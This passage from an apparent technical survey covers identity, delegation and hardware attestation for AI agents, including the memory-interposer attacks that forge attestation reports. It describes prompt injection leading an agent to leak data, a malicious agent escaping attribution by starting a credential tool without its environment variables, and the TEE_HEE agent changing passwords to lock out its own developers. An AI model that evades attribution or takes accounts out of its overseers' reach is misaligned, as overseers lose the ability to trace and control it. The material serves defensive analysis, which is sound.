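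SPIRE's default workload keys use P-256, one of the schemes that Valsorda suspects of being weakened. An attacker who needed a day to compute a signing key from a public key would be too late to use a one-hour certificate. The server's key is a better target because it lasts longer and can sign a certificate for any name in the trust domain.

### Separate keys for separate trust zones

Agents often leave messages for each other in a queue. An encrypted connection protects a message only until it reaches the queue, where someone with access could change it before the recipient reads it. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* therefore recommends that the sender sign each message and the recipient check the signature before acting on it. It also recommends separate signing and encryption keys for each trust zone (a group of agents that an organisation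 trusts to the same degree), and warns against sharing one encryption key among all agents.

Suppose Alder has 15 purchasing agents in one zone and five payment agents in another, and each zone has its own signing key. A thief who steals the purchasing zone's key can forge messages from any of the 15, but not from the payment agents.

In its guidance, AWS also promises proof of which specific agent sent a message. A key for a whole zone can't provide that, because if Clerk can use it, Clerk can sign a message as any other purchasing agent. The recipient would need either a separate key for each agent or the signing service's records of who requested each signature. AWS considers ordinary connection security typically sufficient for agents that communicate directly within one zone.

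### Tying an identity to one connection

Many services accept access tokens, which work for anyone who copies them. A service can instead require the agent to prove that it holds a particular signing key. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) proposes tying that proof to a single connection.

The method uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The two ends of a TLS connection share secret keys, from which both can compute a value e that is different for every connection. The agent signs e together with its grant g, a signed statement of what it may do. Roughly, the server checks:

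Verify(pk, (e, g), s) = 1

If someone copies the signature s to another connection, the server there computes a different e and the check fails.

The server must also check that the grant matches what it expected, including the agent, the task and the requested operation. Otherwise it might accept genuine credentials for the wrong purpose, which Okutomi calls context diversion. For example, a server that checked only which machine was connecting might mistake Teller for Clerk.

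The agent needs a new proof whenever it reconnects. The basic method also fails if a company such as Cloudflare decrypts the traffic in between, because the agent and the website then no longer share a connection. Okutomi submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual in July 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

### Delegation from a user to a tool

A certificate identifies Clerk but doesn't show what the bakery's owner allowed it to do. Suppose she asks Clerk to buy flour, Clerk starts a sub-agent called Scout to compare mills, and Scout uses an ordering tool to place the order. Each of them passes on part of its authority in a signed grant:

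| From | To | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Clerk | Buy flour for up to €500 | 6:00 p.m. |
| Clerk | Scout | Buy flour from the mill for up to €400 | 10:00 a.m. |
| Scout | Ordering tool | Order 20 sacks from the mill for €380 | 9:05 a.m. |

Each grant must contain the recipient's public key, the permitted actions, an expiry time and a hash of the previous grant so that the mill can check the chain. The hash prevents someone from attaching Scout's grant to a broader one. The mill checks the grants like a certificate chain, starting from the owner's public key. It also checks that no grant expires later than the one before it, and that the ordering tool signed the request. If Scout authorises an order for €600, the chain fails because Scout's limit is €400.

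These checks don't limit total spending. Clerk could start ten sub-agents and give each a limit of €400. Every chain would pass, but together the sub-agents could spend €4,000 when the intended total was €500, so someone has to keep a running total. The mill also can't tell whether an order follows an instruction such as "find a good deal", because the instruction sets no limit to check the order against.

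Okutomi also points out that Clerk may have created Scout's signing key and kept a copy, in which case Clerk could have made Scout's signature. To rule this out, the mill would need evidence that the key is in hardware that Clerk can't use.

The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is developing formats for a workload's credential and for a proof the workload signs with each request. Otsuka and colleagues group WIMSE with SPIFFE in their table of standards, and this is the only entry they rate as ready for production. But they note that both cover only identity, so the permissions in a delegation chain have to come from elsewhere.

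Otsuka and colleagues found two partial answers in their survey. AIMS, a draft that individuals submitted to the WIMSE group, combines existing standards and covers an agent's whole life from creation to removal, but its security sections were unfinished in April. The OpenID Foundation proposed tokens that show an agent is acting on a user's behalf, so the agent doesn't have to impersonate the user. This proposal relies on asking the user for consent, which Otsuka and colleagues think cannot keep up with autonomous agents. The foundation's white paper, edited by South (2025), lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions.

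NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* mentions another specification in development, Transaction Tokens. These would carry the original permission through a series of calls between people and agents, with the aim of narrowing it at each step.

### Testing the layers in a simulation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combined several of these checks and measured what each one added. They simulated eight organisations, each with five AI agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. Each organisation has its own certificate authority, which may vouch only for its own agents, and no root stands above them all. Four layers of ordinary code, outside the AI models, can block a request:

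- **Identity** checks that the sender signed the request with its own key.
- **Trust** checks that a recognised authority issued the sender's certificate, and that nobody has revoked it and it has not expired.
- **Attestation** compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions.
- **Policy** checks each use of a database. It refuses changes requested by another organisation, repeated transactions and bulk reads of financial aid records.

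A fifth layer keeps a signed log and blocks nothing.

The attack tests used two of the organisations. Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks with five wordings, five models and three repeats, or 75 trials for each attack at each step they measured. The table gives the percentage of attempts stopped as they added the layers one by one:

| Attack | No layers | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
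|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent told to leak another office's data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Insider requests a bulk export | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Certificate from an unrecognised authority | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat of a completed transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Substituted model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
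| Poisoned tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Another organisation orders a change to records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Expired certificate* | 54 | 54 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Authority vouches for another organisation* | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered system prompt* | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
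| Average | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

*For these attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only the first column and the layer that stops the attack, and inferred the rest.

With no layers, an attack fails only if the model refuses or doesn't carry it out. One of the five models stopped 93% of the prompt injections and two stopped none. The five also included small and old models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the first column is weak evidence about current agents. Nguyen and Husain treat changes of 10 to 25 points as noise when no layer explains them, and the apparent decline for bulk exports is one of these changes.

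The 100% results are more reliable than the average because a fixed check gives the same answer whatever the model or wording. In the substituted-model attack, the new model did the assigned task, so only a comparison with the approved model could reveal the change. Policy stopped fewer attacks because its rules apply only to particular actions. For instance, the rule against repeated transactions checks for a transaction number that some models left out.

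The average depends on which attacks the designers chose. For the 11 attacks they measured at every step, it rose from 40% to 80%. The three others they added all reached 100%, which raised the final average to 84%. If they had added 14 more prompt injections and the layers had again stopped 52% of the attempts, the final average would have been 68%.

Nguyen and Husain's simulation of their own design can show that the checks work as intended and don't get in the way of ordinary tasks, but not how the design would fare against an attacker who studied it for weaknesses. The agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without the layers and 92% with them, and the checks took about 0.17 milliseconds per request. Nguyen and Husain name several weaknesses themselves. They call the unrecognised certificate a "stolen certificate", but a thief with a genuine certificate and its key would pass the first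 two layers until someone revoked it. All eight organisations also ran in one program, so the simulation didn't test how quickly news of a revocation would reach independent organisations.

In the version that Nguyen and Husain released, the attestation layer relies on the computer running an agent to report the agent's model and prompt, so an intruder who controls that computer can send a false report. Hardware evidence about the machine could make this harder, but they have not built it.

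### An engineer and an agent on one laptop

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) presents a system built for engineers who run coding agents on their own laptops, and its weak point is also self-reporting. An agent normally uses the engineer's account, so if a storage folder disappears from the company's Amazon cloud, the log names the engineer whether the engineer or the agent deleted it.

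Steele wrote a small program that requests cloud credentials on the laptop. It looks for environment variables that coding agents set when they start other programs, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID. The program reports what it finds to the company's identity service, which signs a token that names the engineer, the agent and the session. Amazon then records these details in its log. The company could also write a rule that lets an engineer read certain files but refuses the same request from the engineer's agent.

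An agent could try to replace the program with one that always reports a human. Steele addresses this with App Attest, which Apple added to the Mac in macOS 27. It lets a server verify that a request came from an untampered copy of a particular app. The server can then trust that Steele's program reported what it found.

As Steele acknowledges, however, a malicious agent could start the program without the environment variables and appear to be the engineer. App Attest would still pass, because nobody had altered the program. An engineer could also set the variable by hand to blame an agent. Steele's sample log entry records the evidence as "env", short for environment, so an investigator can at least see where the claim came from. He calls the detection best-effort and intends it for tracing accidents, where the agent has no reason to hide.

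If the agent had its own user account, the evidence would come from the operating system's kernel, as in SPIRE, and the agent could not change it by deleting a variable.

### NIST's position

In its August post, NIST also objects to running agents under a person's local account, because an agent can then impersonate that person with all of their permissions. It recommends confining local agents, for example in a tightly controlled container. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived, narrow in scope, and usable only with the intended service. For companies, NIST names SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 as existing standards that can provide much of this. Shops and other consumer services have a harder task, since they don't control their customers' agents and may not be able to tell a customer from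 an agent using that customer's password.

NIST also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because of the same fatigue that Sambrook and Sovio left untested in their keystore.

The post grew out of a proposed project to demonstrate identity standards for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put the project out for comment in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST published a second post in the series, on design principles, in October.

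NIST treats established identity standards as the foundation for agents. Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that identity for agents "must be designed from first principles" because systems built for people assume a lasting individual with legal standing. Nguyen and Husain's results partly support NIST's position, since their design uses no new cryptography and still stopped every attempt to use an expired or unrecognised certificate. The design gave no protection against prompt injection, and a new identity system wouldn't either, because a misled agent is still the agent the system is supposed to recognise.

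## Confidential virtual machines: proving what code a server runs

Some server processors can supply the hardware evidence that Nguyen and Husain's simulation lacked. For confidential virtual machines, these processors measure the software themselves and sign the result with a key meant to stay out of the operator's reach.

Cloud companies divide each server into virtual machines, which they rent to different customers. A program called the hypervisor manages these machines and can normally read all their memory. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory to keep the hypervisor and the cloud company's staff from reading it. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program, called an enclave. All three are trusted execution environments, which shield running code and data from the rest of the machine and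 can attest to what they run.

Suppose the bakery wants Clerk to compare confidential price offers from several mills. Alder runs Clerk on a rented server, and the bakery doesn't want the cloud company or Alder's staff to read the offers. Before sending them, the bakery's software requests evidence of what code the server is running.

### From the chip to the user

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD's chips produce this evidence. Each chip contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, with its own firmware (low-level software). A request from the bakery might go like this:

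1. When the virtual machine starts, the secure processor hashes its initial memory. This hash is the measurement.
2. The bakery's software sends a nonce.
3. Software inside the virtual machine generates a key pair. It asks the secure processor for a report that includes the nonce and a hash of the new public key.
4. The secure processor adds the measurement, the machine's settings and its own firmware version, then signs the report. The signing key is unique to that chip and firmware version.
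5. The bakery's software gets the chip's certificate from AMD and checks the chain up to AMD's root key.
6. It compares the report with the values it expects. If they match, it encrypts the price offers so that only the holder of the new private key can read them.

Write R for the report, s for its signature, m for the measurement, v for the firmware version, n for the nonce and pk for the virtual machine's public key. The bakery chooses an expected measurement m₀ and a minimum firmware version v₀. Once the certificate chain has passed, the rule is:

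Send the secret if Verify(chip's key, R, s) = 1, and m = m₀, and v ≥ v₀, and R contains n and SHA-256(pk).

The version check protects against old firmware with known security holes. In AMD's earlier designs, a chip's attestation key never changed. An attacker could install old firmware, break into it, take the key and sign reports that claimed any version. AMD now derives the key from a secret seed through a chain of hashes. In simplified form, s₂₅₅ is the seed, and each step down is:

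sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version i receives sᵢ and derives its signing key from it. An attacker who breaks version 10 can compute s₉ and s₈, but computing s₁₁ would require reversing the hash. The attacker can therefore forge reports for version 10 and older, which the bakery rejects if v₀ is 11.

Intel's chain has an extra link. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that an Intel-signed enclave holds the chip's Provisioning Certification Key. That key certifies a second key, which signs the reports, which Intel calls quotes.

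### What the measurement covers

The chip measures only the virtual machine's starting contents, which may be little more than a small loader. Measured boot extends the evidence to software that loads later. As each component hashes the next, a TPM, which may be a software version inside the virtual machine, adds the hash to a running total r:

new r = SHA-256(old r followed by SHA-256(component))

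Changing any component, or the order in which the components load, changes the final hash. But the evidence covers only what was hashed. Shen and Qin cite an attack in which a malicious host inserted code into a virtual machine's kernel through hardware tables that the measurement did not cover. Memory encryption doesn't protect files on disk, so *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) warns against saving anything sensitive there.

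The bakery also needs a source for m₀. If Alder just publishes a hash, a match shows only that the server runs the program Alder chose, and that program might email every price offer to a rival. Someone has to inspect the source code and show that it produces the measured program, for instance with a reproducible build. The bakery can rely on an auditor who has done both.

Few customers will write their own verifier. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a service that checks the evidence and returns a signed token, an example of the passport model. It suggests using the service only "if your trust model allows it", so the service is unsuitable for a bakery that wants protection from Google.

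### Adding the GPU

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Even if the main processor protected its memory, an ordinary GPU would expose the model's weights and the bakery's prompts to the hypervisor. NVIDIA's H100 and some other GPUs have a confidential mode, with separate attestation that leads back to NVIDIA.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe a way to join the two kinds of evidence. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's report, which covers its identity, its firmware version and whether it supports confidential computing. It then opens an encrypted connection on which both ends authenticate themselves. When it requests the main processor's report, it supplies three values:

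- the user's nonce
- a hash of the GPU's report
- a hash of the public key for the user's session

The user receives both reports and checks that the second value matches the GPU's. A match shows that software in the virtual machine presented that GPU report. The user still has to trust the software to have connected only to that GPU, which is why the software's measurement matters. An attacker who can forge the main processor's report can attach a genuine GPU report from a different computer. Chuang and colleagues did this with an NVIDIA attestation, and their own unprotected workload passed the check.

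### Tying the evidence to one connection

If the report didn't include a hash of the session's public key, an attacker's server could forward the bakery's nonce to a genuine server running Clerk and return that server's report. Every check would pass, and the bakery would encrypt its price offers for the attacker. Bryan Parno described a relay like this in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack. In his version, malware on a user's computer passed off evidence from the attacker's own TPM as evidence from the computer's TPM.

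The key hash stops this simple relay attack. The attacker can still pass messages along but can't read them, because the private key stays in the genuine virtual machine. An ordinary website certificate would not be enough, since Alder could use the same certificate on a protected server and an unprotected one.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on tests of attested TLS, which adds attestation evidence to an encrypted web connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tried seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection. None prevented a relay attack in which the client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the systems affected.

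Attestation identifies the software but usually not the particular server. An attacker who owns a server of an accepted type and has stolen its keys can divert the bakery's connection to that server, and the binding will still hold.

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested connections and is using mathematical proofs to check the design. An IETF draft list of requirements covers AI agents and is meant to apply to chips from any company.

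### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation to protect requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Each server sends its attestation to the user's device, which can check the software measurements against a public transparency log, according to Converge Digest. The device encrypts the request only to servers whose software is in the log.

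The log makes it harder to give one person a special version that records their requests. If Apple left such a version out of the log, the person's iPhone would not use it. If Apple logged it, outside researchers could find it, but they would have to examine the program closely because a harmful version can still appear in the log.

Apple publishes the compiled programs and provides research tools for studying them. Few users could study the programs themselves, because compiled code is harder to read than source code. Users still depend on Apple for software updates, since their devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

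In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors using TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip. Besides using confidential virtual machines, Apple also considers it necessary to control and publish the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software, because a hostile host might still learn secrets from side effects such as timing.

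To guard against hardware tampering, Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google server in the system. For the parts that could leak user data, the attestation must trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so a thief with only Intel's or only Google's key could not fake the evidence. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the program that reads users' requests should not expose the keys.

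The Google version started as a preview, with full protections due to be phased in over the summer. Apple also promised to give security researchers access to live servers, and to publish an updated security guide later in the year. Converge Digest reports that Apple reserves its highest level of confidential AI service for systems that also defend against hardware tampering and sophisticated side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a computer's timing or other side effects.

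Apple supplements the cryptography with an audit by Ernst & Young of the controls on the system that provisions PCC servers (Apple, 2026). An audit can examine how staff handle keys and equipment, which a hash cannot verify. The audit period ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres.

### Several agents in one virtual machine

Bodea and colleagues found that giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine is slow and wasteful for a company with hundreds of agents. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start, so starting 100 one after another would take half an hour. An AMD server can also run only about 500 confidential virtual machines at once. The researchers' system, Omega, puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and separates them with a layer called the Trusted Agent Platform.

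Omega uses privilege levels that AMD's hardware enforces within a virtual machine:

| Level | What runs there | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | A small monitor with a software TPM | AMD's secure processor |
| Middle | The Trusted Agent Platform, and an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their actions | The monitor's TPM |
| Lowest | The agents and the language model service | The platform's attestation service |

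Programs at the lowest level can't read the platform's memory. The hardware doesn't separate two agents at that level, so the platform separates them by controlling which memory each can use. If Alder ran Clerk and Teller this way, a flaw in Clerk should not expose Teller's data, but a flaw in the platform could expose both agents' data.

Attestation also happens in layers. A user checks the processor, the GPU and the platform once, then sends tasks over the same encrypted connection. The first time an application runs, the platform measures its code, models, policy and any LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model. After each task, it hashes the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and combines the hashes with the stored measurements in a new report. Reusing the stored measurements avoids measuring a multi-gigabyte model again for every request.

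The evidence can include prompts as well as code and weights. If Alder included Clerk's standing instructions in the measured application, the bakery could detect a change to them. The bakery could also check which model produced a price comparison without relying on Alder's claim.

A policy limits what each agent may do. Clerk's policy might allow it to call a price-list tool and send messages to Teller. If a malicious web page contains instructions that lead Clerk to try sending the prices to an email tool, the orchestrator blocks the call because the tool isn't on the list. The same page could still cause Clerk to send Teller a false price, since the policy allows those messages. A policy that also checked message contents could be stricter, but someone would have to write a rule for each harmful case.

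Omega records actions in an encrypted log. Each entry has a counter that only increases, so a cloud company that restored an old copy of the log could not pass it off as current. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega performed as well as an unprotected system in tests with an AMD server and an H100. They also report that agents in one machine exchanged messages more than ten times as fast as agents in separate confidential machines.

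Omega assumes that the chips work correctly and does not defend against physical or side-channel attacks. In autumn 2025, three sets of results showed how much depends on the assumption that nobody attacks the chips physically.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

The attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the server's main board, so the attacker needs access to the inside of the server. Memory encryption was supposed to limit what such an attacker could learn, but Intel and AMD had weakened it when they moved from protecting small programs on PCs to protecting whole virtual machines on servers.

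Write x for the data, a for its address in memory and k for the processor's secret key. The memory contains:

c = E(k, a, x)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext directly but can tell when a value repeats, and with enough known examples can work out what the value was. Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs used a different input to encrypt each write, so repeated values produced different ciphertexts. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up to increase the memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

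WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used this weakness to extract an attestation key from an SGX server. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment, mostly second-hand, cost under $1,000. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says the attack took less than 45 minutes. With the key, the researchers joined a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain designed to keep its users' data private, and received the secret from which the network derives its other keys.

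TEE.fail extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and to TDX. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They also changed the server's operating system kernel, which an operator can do but someone with only physical access can't. They extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a fully updated machine that Intel's attestation system rated as trusted. They could then sign SGX and TDX reports for software running unprotected on any computer.

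Chuang and colleagues tested what this meant for real services. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, could read the service's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They also defeated the protection for applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs under TDX. For Secret Network, they extracted a network key directly from an enclave, so better protection for Intel's attestation key would not have stopped them.

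AMD's attestation key was better protected because a separate processor does the signing, as *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* explains. But Chuang and colleagues could still extract signing keys that a program used inside an AMD virtual machine. If Clerk kept its order-signing key there, a thief could copy it even though the server's attestation was genuine.

Battering RAM cost even less. According to KU Leuven, researchers there and at the University of Birmingham spent under €50 building an interposer that redirects memory accesses. On Intel's SGX it gave them access to protected memory, and on AMD's chips it let them replay another virtual machine's state to get around the measurement. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

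A year later, some of the same researchers published *DDRop*, a stronger attack on DDR5 servers (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). They built an interposer that makes the server discard some writes. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption keeps data confidential but doesn't show whether it is current. The device takes minutes to install and is harder to notice than earlier DDR5 equipment because it runs at the memory's normal speed. On TDX, the researchers used it to switch a virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports.

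| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 memory | Attestation key | Forged SGX reports |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory | Bypassed AMD's measurement; exposed SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel certification key, and keys used by programs | Forged SGX and TDX reports |
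| DDRop, September 2026 | Small, low-cost board | TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Control over which writes take effect | Forged TDX reports |

### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but they say the attacks fall outside their threat models, which define the attackers a product is designed to resist. Intel (2025) said in response to WireTap and Battering RAM that, against an attacker with physical access, its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection from altered or replayed data. It had published this limitation in 2021 and did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail.

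AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned fix for TEE.fail, for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer about Battering RAM's method of redirecting memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel recommends an integrity mode on some newer server chips that gives extra protection against redirected memory, but it doesn't present the mode as a remedy for the other attacks.

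*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic, partly because Intel discontinued the stronger PC version of SGX for performance reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will also drop the server version in favour of TDX, and plans to add post-quantum cryptography. That addition matters because Intel's current quotes use P-256, so someone who broke that scheme could forge them without touching a server.

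The chip makers' exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company. The bank may worry that an intruder will take over the hypervisor, or that an administrator in another country will read its data. Neither can install an interposer without physical access to the server. The bank still has to trust the company to secure its buildings and supervise its staff, but it no longer has to trust every administrator who has remote access.

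The exclusion is much harder to accept when the attestation is supposed to guard against the operator. An operator who owns the server can open it at leisure and replace its kernel, which is all TEE.fail requires. This is normal in a permissionless network, where anyone may contribute a server. It also matters for an AI agent whose only signing key is in such a machine, because the owner may be able to take the key.

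A large network makes matters worse if it accepts every genuine chip, since an attacker needs only one broken machine to start signing false reports. Suppose there are 1,000 operators and each independently has a 0.1% chance of extracting a key. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A network can limit the damage by giving each machine its own secret instead of sharing one master secret among them all. Secret Network's machines shared one, so a break-in at a single operator exposed everyone's data. With separate secrets, a thief would get only the data users had sent to the compromised machine or to fake machines attested with its key.

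### Proving where a machine is

If physical security matters, a relying party needs to know who has the server. Timing seems to offer a way to check, because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply takes t seconds, the machine can be no farther away than:

distance ≤ 300,000 km per second × t ÷ 2

But the reply time also includes the time the chip takes to sign. The TPM in Sambrook and Sovio's tests took about 350 milliseconds, for which the formula gives a radius of 52,500 kilometres, more than the distance between any two places on Earth. Even a two-millisecond reply would give a radius of 300 kilometres, large enough to include both a data centre and the attacker's garage.

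Other proposals rely on someone who knows where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* has an organisation endorse the machines it takes responsibility for. Intel suggests that owners identify the certificates of the processors they control, so that a relying party can recognise those processors. Apple's ledger of Google servers has a similar purpose.

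In the simplest version, the relying party keeps a list L of approved chips and adds one condition to the earlier rule:

chip's identifier ∈ L

A key from a server in someone's garage then fails the check, even though the chip maker certified it. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were adopting location checks or lists of this kind after the 2025 attacks. However, a network that adopted hardware attestation to avoid trusting operators now has to trust whoever decides which chips belong on the list, and newcomers need that party's permission to join.

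A list also doesn't rule out an attack inside an approved building. Maintenance staff, KU Leuven's example, could still steal a key there, and it would belong to an approved chip. Regular inspections, or a second root of trust from another company as in Apple's design, would make such a theft harder to exploit.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Some attacks published in 2026 fall within the chip makers' threat models because they use only software. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They combined a flaw in code that AMD can't change after manufacture with missing write protection on the part of the chip that stores the seed. The attacker must control the host and be able to reinstall old firmware, which is possible through a server's remote management tools.

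With the seed s₂₅₅, an attacker can compute sᵢ for every firmware version and forge a report for any of them. The bakery's check that v ≥ v₀ no longer helps, because the attacker can sign a report containing the newest version number.

Shen and Qin reported the extraction to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on another one that exploits a flaw disclosed in 2021. That reply is unconvincing because AMD's remedy for the older flaw was to let users recognise outdated firmware through attestation, and the stolen seed defeats that remedy. For important secrets, a relying party would be safer refusing Milan chips altogether.

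Shen and Qin suggest that future chips could derive the key from both the firmware's version number and a hash of the firmware. Altered firmware would then get the wrong key. But AMD could no longer issue two firmware releases under one version number, and new firmware could not produce attestations for older versions.

In September 2026, *Mior* (2026) presented another software attack on SEV-SNP. A malicious host interferes with the chip's internal connections during startup, so that the secure processor fails to set up memory protection and doesn't detect the failure. The host can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes a separate flaw, CVE-2026-40671, that lets a host recover some of a virtual machine's data from traces left in the processor's cache.

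Intel's machines have also leaked information to their hosts. Researchers recovered users' prompts from a TDX machine by watching which parts of memory a language model's software accessed while splitting the text into tokens. This kind of attack can let the operator learn what a user wrote even when the software and the attestation are both genuine.

Firmware updates can fix some of these flaws, and the relying party can then raise v₀ so that unpatched machines fail. But *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* points out that nobody can revoke data after releasing it. If the bakery sent its price offers in August and learned of a flaw in September, a new attestation could protect only the offers it had yet to send.

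## Agents that hold their own keys: how far trustless deployment can go

A confidential virtual machine can generate a signing key that its operator never sees. Some developers have used this to build agents that have their own accounts and money, and that nobody, including the people who launched them, should be able to impersonate or alter. The aim is a trustless deployment, which others can rely on without trusting its operator or any other single party.

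### An agent that changed its own passwords

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that appeared on Twitter (now X) in June 2024, prompted an early attempt to let an agent hold its own keys. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) write that the chatbot independently manages its account and cryptocurrency wallet, and that it became the first crypto millionaire. According to Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, however, people still had to post the chatbot's replies or manage its passwords, so outsiders could not tell which posts the AI had written.

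Later in 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and from Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, launched an agent called TEE_HEE. (A blockchain is a public record that many independent computers maintain together.) The agent ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine and posted to X every 30 minutes.

Its Ethereum wallet was the easy part, since whoever has a wallet's signing key can spend from it. The program generated that key inside the virtual machine and never sent it out. The X account was harder because people had created it and knew the password. The program took it over like this:

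1. A developer gave the program the address and password of a mailbox at Cock.li, an email provider that lets people open accounts with no recovery option.
2. The program checked that the mailbox had no recovery option, then changed its password to a new one that only the program had.
3. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and made the mailbox the account's contact address.
4. It removed any phone number and connected apps and ended all other sessions, since a developer could have used any of these to get back in.
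5. It requested an attestation report from the processor and included the account's name in it.

An outsider checks the report's signature and measurement as they would for any confidential virtual machine, comparing the measurement with the hash they get by building the published source code themselves. They also check that the report contains the account's name.

Intel's chip can't check who controls an X account. The account name in the signed attestation is evidence of control only because the source code shows that the program adds the name after changing the passwords, so an outsider has to read the code as well as check the signature.

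### What could end the agent's control

The developers limited the agent's exclusive control to the first seven days after launch. The program would then print its passwords to a log they could read, so they could recover the account or pass it to another agent.

X could have ended the agent's control sooner by suspending the account or resetting its password. Cock.li could have reset the mailbox's password and then used the mailbox to request a new password for the X account. The attestation does not cover either company's servers.

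The virtual machine had no administrator login, so the hosting company could not log in to it, but it could switch the machine off. With physical access it might also have extracted the keys. TEE_HEE used dstack, the toolkit whose protection Chuang and colleagues later defeated. Flashbots deals with such attacks by letting operators run its current systems only in vetted cloud environments, so its users rely on the cloud companies to guard the machines.

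Nobody could update the program while it ran. A new version would have had a different hash and needed the old version's passwords, which the developers would have had to get through the seven-day release.

The language model ran outside the virtual machine. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. The developers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. If someone there had replaced a reply with their own text, TEE_HEE would have posted it. The attestation was good evidence that no developer had the password that week, but it could not show that an AI had written the posts.

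### ERC-8004 and its three registries

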